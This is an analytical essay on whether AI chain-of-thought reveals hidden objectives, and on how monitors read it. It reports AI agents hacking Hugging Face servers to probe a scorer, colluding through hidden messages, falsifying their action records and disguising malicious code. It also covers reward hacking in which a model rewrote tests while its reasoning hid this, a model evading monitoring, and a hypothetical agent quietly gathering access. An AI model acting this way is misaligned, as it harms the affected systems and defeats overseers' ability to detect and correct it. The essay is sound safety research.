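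The amount of planning that fits into one pass is also growing. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) cites recent studies in which newer models connected several facts in one pass and solved longer problems without writing. The need for text is therefore a good reason to doubt that current transformers make elaborate hidden plans, but a much weaker reason to think their text reveals what they are planning for.

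### What the agents' reasoning revealed about the Hugging Face attack

When a model writes down its options and compares them, the comparison may show the criteria it is using to choose. Investigators relied partly on such text after AI agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

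OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, the flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks, the flag can't be retrieved by exploiting that weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 joined the attack.

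According to their transcripts and messages, the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated. An investigator who saw only their actions would have struggled to explain why they spent days on a problem they had already solved.

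In at least one place, the reasoning contained a short written search, with two options, an assessment of each and a choice. Agent 49903 considered whether to tamper with a program that the scorer might run. It wrote that a strict judge would reject the trick, and that the trick would help only if the calculated flag was wrong. It put its confidence in the flag at over 90% and the risk that the trick would backfire at over 10%, and decided to "Keep simple". The agent was evidently choosing the option more likely to pass the test.

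Other passages fit this standard less well. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information, and one described this as altruistic. METR concluded that agents had recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the shared research on cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

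The investigation shows fairly well what the agents were trying to do during those days, but not what objective, if any, the models carry from one task to the next. A drive to pass tests, a drive to help other agents and a habit of following whatever instructions arrive could all have produced much of the same text. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took requests from one another. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover these questions.

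The investigators also could not test whether the written reasons caused the actions. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, so METR could not run it again with a reason removed or reversed, a test researchers have done with open models.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, do most of the analysis. Copies of the same model had made up the other 5% of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. At least 96 transcripts also contained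 false records of the agents' own actions, although all the ones METR found were small and obvious tests.

The agents showed great interest in falsifying the records of their actions, but apparently none in falsifying their reasoning. METR doesn't know why, but one explanation it considers is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, so the models may not have learned to treat it as affecting their score. If so, investigators learned as much as they did partly because of a training policy that a developer can change.

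### Tests of what a monitor can detect

The METR investigation took place after the damage was done. Developers would prefer to detect bad behaviour as it happens, and they use other language models, called monitors, to read the chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests for how well this works, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Engels and colleagues both describe:

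- In intervention tests, researchers change the prompt in a way that affects the model's behaviour. The monitor has to work out from the text that the change made a difference.
- In process tests, the model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, such as one that requires a particular theorem. The monitor has to find evidence of one of these solutions in the reasoning.
- In outcome-property tests, the result shows something about how the model reached it. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find signs of this.

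The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. According to Engels and colleagues, monitors that can read the chain of thought do much better on these tests than those that cannot. Guan and colleagues also found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

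These results support the claim that written reasoning often reveals what influenced a model. They are less helpful for finding an unknown mesa-objective, because researchers must already know the property they are testing for, such as a trick they expect the model to use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which researchers look for questions that a reader of the text cannot answer, even though the text must contain the information.

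### Designs that allow longer unwritten chains

The argument that long plans need text depends on how ordinary transformers work. Other designs can increase opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation between readable points. The table applies formulas from Brown-Cohen and colleagues and from Sheffield and colleagues to a hypothetical model with 60 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning. It counts only passes through a layer and steps from one position to the next, not the arithmetic within them.

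| Design | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 |
| Looped transformer that runs all its layers twice | 120 |
| Text diffusion with 48 rounds of revision, if nothing between rounds is readable | 2,880 |
| Recurrent blocks that pass a state from each position to the next | 10,060 |
| Activations fed back in place of written tokens | 600,000 |
| Long-term memory that stores activations | No fixed limit |

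Looping increases depth by a factor that the developers choose. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even a doubling would match years of growth in ordinary models. Feeding activations back has a much larger effect, because the chain then grows with the length of the reasoning. The argument that long plans must appear in text would no longer apply, unless researchers could read the activations.

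It is uncertain whether leading developers will switch to such designs. Engels and colleagues note that writing a token discards most of what the network has computed, which gives developers an incentive to let models pass on more of it. But they also note that training on human text makes models good at reasoning in words, and that finding a better method may take a great deal of further training.

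### DiffusionGemma and what counts as readable

DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, shows how much these figures depend on a judgement about what people can read. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token at a time. Between rounds, it passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position. This list is a weighted mixture of the embeddings of likely tokens for that position.

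Engels and colleagues calculate an upper bound on opaque serial depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model corresponding to DiffusionGemma. If DiffusionGemma's mixtures are unreadable, a chain can run through all 48 rounds, and its bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the ordinary model's. If the mixtures are readable, the bound is only 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's. In practice DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would reduce the higher ratio to between seven and ten.

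To find out which figure was more appropriate, Engels and colleagues limited the mixtures to tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. They then looked at these tokens in answers to 800 prompts from real users. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the tokens matched, or were similar in meaning to, a token that the model finally wrote at or near that position. The mixtures seem to consist mostly of guesses at the final text.

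This is good evidence for the lower figure, but it isn't conclusive. The restricted mixtures still gave each token a precise weight, and those weights could carry information that a list of words would not show. Sheffield and colleagues also use a stricter standard, which excludes mixtures of tokens because nothing in human text corresponds to a blend of several words. The higher figure seems right by that standard.

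The intermediate rounds can also contain rejected candidates that are missing from the finished text. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer first and explain afterwards. In the third round, it gave similar weight to a version with a one-digit answer and a version with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. In the next round it favoured 9. After filling in its explanation, it changed the answer to 8, which is correct. The final text shows only a correct answer followed by a justification. The earlier attempts are visible in the intermediate guesses, though longer alternatives might be hard to piece together. So far, Engels and colleagues have seen the model keep two versions open only to settle the spacing of the text, not to choose between options with different meanings.

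DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored similarly on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought. But DiffusionGemma never cheated on the one outcome-property test available, so the comparison doesn't show whether a monitor would detect such cheating. It also writes long answers in blocks, and each finished block is ordinary text that the next one builds on. Engels and colleagues warn that other diffusion models could be much harder to read, particularly after extensive reinforcement learning.

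### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of its leading models, on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" and found it at most output lengths. Shorter outputs alone are therefore unlikely to explain it.

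The decline does not show that Astra searches more in its activations. A model could do the same amount of reasoning in text and leave out more of what a monitor looks for, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor. Astra sometimes succeeded in tests that instruct models to evade monitoring, where earlier models mostly struggled. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause of the decline unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with a deeper design being an important factor.

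OpenAI also reported that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This would be reassuring if the flagging method works equally well on both models. If the flags came from a monitor that relied on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misaligned behaviour. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

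OpenAI has said less about Astra's design, beyond chief scientist Pachocki's statement that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki also co-authored the 2025 paper on monitoring the chain of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that the paper called the method valuable but "fragile".

If Pachocki's figure covers everything that happens between one written token and the next, it rules out long chains of fed-back activations, which would multiply the depth by hundreds or thousands, but it doesn't rule out a looped transformer. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep. That would allow longer hidden searches than before, but Astra would still have to write down the results of any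 search with hundreds of dependent steps.

Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy its looped design and extend it until nobody could read how their models reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies could report each model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a publicly documented model, without revealing their designs. Pachocki's comparison takes this form, but OpenAI has never published the design of GPT-4, so outsiders cannot work out Astra's depth.

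## The case that written search makes hidden mesa-optimizers a larger worry

Some critics of the 2019 worry about mesa-optimizers argued that training would rarely produce one because a forward pass is poorly suited to search. Written reasoning removes much of that obstacle. It lets a reader watch the search, but it also lets the model search for much longer, and the standard the model uses to judge options can stay in the weights rather than appear in the text. Models learn to search this way through training that rewards results, and that training may gradually change what the written words mean.

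### The loop that critics thought was missing

*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* gives a detailed version of the critics' argument. It argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who compares training with evolution. Evolution selected people for having offspring, yet people came to want sex for its own sake and invented contraception. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to acquire similarly unintended goals. The essay accepts that evolution produced optimizers inside human brains, but attributes this to something that transformers lack.

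A single forward pass has no loop. A neuron can fire many times in a lifetime, so a circuit that evolved once can keep proposing and scoring options for decades. The essay treats a forward pass as the counterpart of a lifetime, and within one pass a transformer would need a separate copy of its evaluator for each round of search. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training favours search because a search routine is simple. The essay's answer is that the routine is simple in a programming language, which has loops, but not in a network that has to encode each round separately.

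The essay goes too far when it adds that gradient descent improves each weight separately and so is unlikely to assemble parts that only work together. Training calculates each adjustment as if the other weights were fixed, but then changes all the weights at once. Saparov's transformers did learn a method of exploring graphs that spans several layers. The essay's author once thought that research on transformers running a form of gradient descent internally had refuted the whole argument, but later decided it had not, because the result came from simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems.

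For a reasoning model, the argument about loops supports the opposite conclusion. The software runs the same weights for every token, so a 10,000-token chain of thought uses them 10,000 times before the training program scores the answer. A single evaluator in those weights can therefore assess every candidate the model writes.

Reinforcement learning also gives the model a reason to develop such an evaluator. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the probability of a correct answer as

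π(*y* | *x*) = Σ π(*z* | *x*) · π(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where *x* is the question, *y* is the correct answer and the sum runs over every chain of thought *z* that the model might write. Training can raise this probability by making useful chains more likely, and a chain that contains a good search is useful. Suppose that 10% of a model's proposals are correct. It accepts every correct proposal and 10% of the wrong ones, and keeps proposing until it accepts something. Its answer is then correct with probability

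0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.53.

If training makes the evaluator accept only 1% of the wrong proposals, the probability of a correct answer rises to 0.92, even though the proposals are no better. Rewarding correct answers therefore rewards a good evaluator in the weights, and such an evaluator is a large part of the optimizer that critics thought training would not find.

### Demski's objection to o1

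When o1 was new, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski described a danger in this kind of training in *o1 is a bad idea*, which contrasts o1 with GPT-4. Asked for a way to make paperclips, GPT-4 doesn't suggest turning the solar system into paperclips, and it doesn't count the death of all living things as a cure for cancer. It learned rough versions of human concepts from text and mostly applies them as people would. Demski admits that these concepts would fail under strong optimization, but values them anyway. Reinforcement learning adds more optimization, which brings back the older problem of specifying exactly what one wants.

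Developers leave gaps in their specifications. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that, while training on programming tasks, discovered two ways to cheat that affected nearly all of its training environments. Staff had to fix each problem by hand. Until they did, the model would have earned more reward with an evaluator that rated the cheats above honest solutions.

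None of this shows that the search serves a goal the model keeps from one task to the next. The target may come from the prompt, as it does in the 24 puzzle. The critics promise to show that a language model's values should be predictable from its training data and far less relentless than an ideal optimizer's, but their essay breaks off before they do.

It is also uncertain how much reinforcement learning adds. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the commitments of AI agents, mentions evidence that reinforcement learning may mostly re-weight ways of reasoning that the model already had. Sullivan and Koller call this sharpening, but they also cite evidence that models develop new behaviour on tasks that are new to them. Demski's objection is therefore weaker for tasks that a model could nearly do before training, and stronger for the difficult tasks that developers most want it to learn.

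Part of the disagreement comes from comparing reasoning models with different alternatives. In the comments on *o1 is a bad idea*, one reader ranks four designs from safest to least safe:

1. Lightly trained models inside software that people have built around them.
2. Reasoning models with measures to keep their text faithful.
3. Reasoning models without such measures.
4. Recurrent models that can reason without text.

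The reader predicts that ranking the models by capability will give exactly the reverse order. Demski compares o1 with GPT-4, which is near the safe end of this list. People who find written reasoning reassuring compare o1 with a model that could do the same planning unseen, which is at the other end. Reasoning models could be more dangerous than the chatbots before them and still be less dangerous than equally capable recurrent models.

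### A visible comparison and a hidden standard

A model can write out every candidate without stating the standard it uses to choose among them. When it writes "this option is better", an evaluator in its weights produced that judgment, and the reasons given in the text may not be the ones that determined it.

Suppose a travel assistant recommends hotels, and users rate each recommendation before they travel. The developers want the assistant to find good stays, but the ratings reward recommendations that look good. On the first booking, the Harbour hotel is closer to the user's conference than the Station hotel and has better reviews. The assistant writes, "The Harbour is closer and has better reviews, so it is the better choice." It would write this whether it was trying to find the best stay or get the best rating.

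On the next booking, the Park hotel is closer and better reviewed than the Garden, but the assistant has read that noisy building work is about to start next door to the Park. If it cares only about the rating, it can recommend the Park with the same sentence as before, and the sentence will be true. An assistant that always picks the nearest hotel would also recommend the Park. A third test can distinguish between these two assistants by telling the assistant that the user will give the rating after the stay.

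| Standard | Harbour or Station | Garden or Park, rated before the stay | Garden or Park, rated after the stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best stay | Harbour | Garden | Garden |
| The best rating | Harbour | Park | Garden |
| The nearest hotel | Harbour | Park | Park |

Researchers would also have to ask the assistant how noisy the Park will be, since it might choose the Park because it has not connected building work with noise. They would need to repeat the tests with other hotels, because a model samples its tokens and can make an unusual choice by chance. Each test can at best halve the number of possible standards, so ten well-chosen tests could pick out one from about a thousand. But researchers can only design tests for standards they have thought of. Probes that detect signals of correctness are little help, because there is no list of right hotel choices to train them on.

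There is evidence that written reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. According to *TRACE*, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning usually did not mention the hints they had exploited. A preference could likewise influence an answer without appearing in the text.

Defenders of written reasoning can reply that a model that answers immediately reveals neither the candidates it considered nor the standard it used to choose. Researchers who read the assistant's chain of thought can at least see whether it considered the Garden and remembered the building work. They can also test the reasons it gives. If the chain of thought gives distance as the reason for the choice, they can change the hotels' locations and see whether the choice changes. This is a good reply as long as researchers treat the stated reasons as hypotheses. If they simply believe the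 reasons, they may stop testing too early and know less about the model's standard than they think.

### Written plans with an unwritten purpose

A reasoning model can pursue a hidden objective without a hidden search. The mesa-optimizer that researchers worried about in 2019 had to work out the consequences of its options and judge them by its own standard, all inside the network. A reasoning model can work out the consequences in its written reasoning, as part of the user's task, and use its activations only to judge them, which takes few layers.

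Suppose an agent sets up a company's software in 20 steps. Each step has two acceptable configurations, one of which gives the agent slightly wider access to the company's systems. If the agent always chooses the wider access, it can give a sensible reason each time, such as saving the staff a login. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to finish the job, and the agent ends up with the one that gives it the most access. This takes 20 bits of selection, about twice as many as the 24 puzzle, but each choice requires only one simple comparison.

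But an agent that chooses this way can't accept a loss now for a larger gain later. It would refuse to give up some access today to get much more next month, because it prefers wider access at each step. To accept that trade, it would have to plan ahead for its hidden purpose, and a long plan would have to be worked out in the text. The hidden standard by itself produces a steady bias, which is less than the strategic planning that Hubinger and colleagues worried about.

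Some tasks lead the model to write out the forecasts that a hidden mesa-optimizer would otherwise lack. For example, a user may ask for eight complete plans with the likely effects of each over the next year. The model can write honest forecasts and then choose a plan by its own standard, taking into account effects that are months away. But it can choose only among the plans that the user's task leads it to write. Choosing one of eight is only three bits of selection, and all eight may serve its purpose poorly.

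A bias also leaves a pattern. An agent that had no preference and chose at random would take the wider access in all 20 choices only about once in a million jobs. A monitor that counted the choices would notice such a run even if every written reason was plausible. A weaker bias is much harder to detect. An unbiased agent would take the wider access at least 12 times out of 20 in about a quarter of jobs, so investigators would have to combine the records of many jobs to detect a bias of that size. They would also have to know to count choices about access.

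### When reward changes the meaning of the text

A reader can follow a written plan only while its words keep roughly their ordinary meanings. Demski notes that o1's training rewards any text that leads to better answers. This may improve the reasoning but may also encourage "subtle styles of self-prompting", phrases that steer the model towards good answers for reasons unrelated to the phrases' meaning. Demski quotes OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy as saying that reinforcement learning is working properly "when the models cease to speak English in their chain of thought".

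Demski thinks GPT-4 reached its answers, in a weak sense, through its written reasoning, and that o1 puts this at risk. However, the written reasoning of models without reasoning training was never a reliable account of how they reached their answers. Lanham and colleagues found that cutting it short often left the answer unchanged, so o1 puts less at risk than Demski's comparison suggests.

Sullivan and Koller describe signs that the written reasoning of more recent models is drifting away from human language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, mixed English with Chinese. Its developers found that penalizing this made the text more readable but lowered performance. Bilingual people also mix languages, so Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether this counts as drift. In a stronger example, from a 2025 study by Jose, leading reasoning models sometimes interrupted otherwise valid reasoning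 with passages that made no sense to a reader. Removing those passages considerably reduced performance, which suggests that they helped the model reason.

Widespread drift of this kind would undermine the argument that long plans have to be readable. If nobody could read the tokens in a chain of thought, an ordinary transformer's longest unreadable sequence of computation would run through the whole text, as it does in a model that feeds its activations back. Each token would still carry far less information than the activations. But the model's candidates and its verdicts on them would be as hidden in the text as they would be in the activations.

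### How strong the evidence for drift is

Sullivan and Koller measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts *x*:

drift(π) = E[D(P(*z*, *y* | *x*) ‖ π(*z*, *y* | *x*))].

Here P is the probability of a reasoning text and answer in human language, and π is their probability under the model. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts provably limits drift, because the model does worse if π is very small for any text it might have to imitate. Rewarding only the answer sets no such limit.

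They also prove that any limit on drift reduces the highest reward a model can earn, and conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning to get more capable models. The proof does not support this conclusion, because under their definition a model also drifts when it stops making human mistakes. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of at least 0.14 on that question, and a model that is wrong once in a million times has a drift of at least 1.06, even if both write perfect English.

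Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection and argue that if a model kept writing faulty human reasoning but followed it with correct answers, the meaning of its words would have changed. That is true, but the model could instead write correct reasoning, which would earn a high reward and stay readable while increasing the model's measured drift.

Their experiments are more informative than this theorem. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on simple math word problems, running reinforcement learning five times and training on worked solutions five times for each model. They then showed the beginning of each chain of thought, without the question, to three other language models and checked whether these could guess the answer that the model that wrote it would give. In the table, a negative number means that the text was less readable after reinforcement learning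 than after training on worked solutions.

| Model | Correct before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but it tended to generate further questions after answering. Much of its improvement therefore came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and only their text became harder to read. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift is a side effect of learning new kinds of reasoning. The differences remained when they compared versions with similar accuracy.

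Repeated runs also appeared to drift in different directions. The Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse than those trained by imitation at reading the text of other runs. Developers therefore can't assume that a second model trained on the same tasks will make a good monitor for the first.

This is modest evidence from one set of problems and three small models, two of which drifted. The imitation models had learned from clear worked solutions, so they set a high standard for readability. Llama and Gemma still got most problems wrong after reinforcement learning, and some of their text may have been hard to follow because the reasoning was confused. In one example, a model mixed up the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of their models became as illegible as some leading models have.

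### Penalizing unwanted thoughts

Developers could try to prevent these problems by rewarding or penalizing the written reasoning, but the model may then learn to misbehave without revealing it in the text. OpenAI lowered a model's reward during training whenever a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one case, the model's reasoning discussed ordinary ways of fixing a program, and the model then changed a test to pass regardless of what the program did.

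OpenAI notes that this kind of cheating succeeded only because the monitor could read the model's chain of thought but not see its actions. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer can change what a model writes about its choices without fully changing how it chooses. The model still favoured solutions that passed the tests by improper means, but its chain of thought no longer mentioned this. The experiment does not show that the model would have the same preference in other tasks, because the training environments still rewarded cheating that the monitor missed.

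OpenAI recommends that developers avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought. Developers who want to show users a polished version can have a separate model summarize or clean up the text. Avoiding this pressure removes one reason for a model to conceal its intentions, but the chain of thought may still drift when training rewards only the answers. OpenAI's result also does not show that every requirement for clear writing would lead to concealment, since penalizing a model for using a second language is different from penalizing it for mentioning a plan to cheat.

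Commenters on *o1 is a bad idea* disagree about how far a model's written reasoning will drift from ordinary language. One suggests that a model needs its knowledge of ordinary language to decide when to go back and what to try next, and doubts that developers will have enough training data for more ambitious goals to pull it far from that language. This commenter thinks a model is likelier to invent its own language in mathematics, where a program can check so many proofs, but expects that language to be intelligible. Another commenter mentions Shinichi Mochizuki's supposed proof of the abc conjecture, which is written in a kind of mathematical English but is still very hard to understand.

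According to another comment, obvious nonsense can be useful because it would stop readers from assuming they understand the text. The reasoning in OpenAI's experiment gave much less warning because it still looked like an ordinary attempt to solve the task.

### From finding a search to finding its standard

Some of these arguments are compatible with the case for reassurance. Investigators who can read a model's candidates and checks no longer have to find every search among billions of weights, but they still have to find out what the search selects for and whether that standard stays the same from one prompt to the next. On this view, written reasoning changes the focus of the worry about mesa-optimizers from finding the search to identifying its standard, without making the worry larger or smaller.

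Stability matters because a standard that changes with every request is not much of a mesa-objective. Suppose a model gives each option *c* the score

score(*c*) = *r*(*c*) + *b* · *h*(*c*),

where *r* is how well the option meets the request, *h* is how good it will look to whoever rates the model, and *b* is how much the model cares about looking good. If the Garden hotel has *r* = 7 and *h* = 6, and the Park has *r* = 3 and *h* = 9, the model will choose the Park only if *b* is greater than 4/3. Researchers could find a weaker bias by using hotels that are closer in quality.

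They could then estimate *b* on other tasks, such as programming and financial advice. If *b* is near zero everywhere, the model is searching by the standard in the prompt. If it is high only for hotels, the model has a habit that may have come from one part of its training. If it is similar across unrelated tasks, and stays high when the prompt tells the model to ignore appearances, the model is applying a standard of its own. That would be much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by a mesa-objective, even if every step of the search was visible.

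A model might also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Its written reasoning may reveal this, as the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face revealed their expectations about the scorer, but a model trained to avoid incriminating text might not mention the test. Researchers would need to compare the model's choices in obvious tests with its choices in ordinary use, without relying on what it writes about either.

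This view is right about what investigators should look for, but it concludes too quickly that the worry stays the same size. A small bias can do far more harm in an agent carrying out a plan with hundreds of steps than in a model that recommends hotels. Readable reasoning can also reduce the danger. As one comment under *o1 is a bad idea* explains, a faithful chain of thought does not give a model good values, but it lets developers notice when training has given it bad ones and try again. The comment also warns that developers will be reluctant to spend much computing power studying readable models once they have moved on to more capable but less readable ones.
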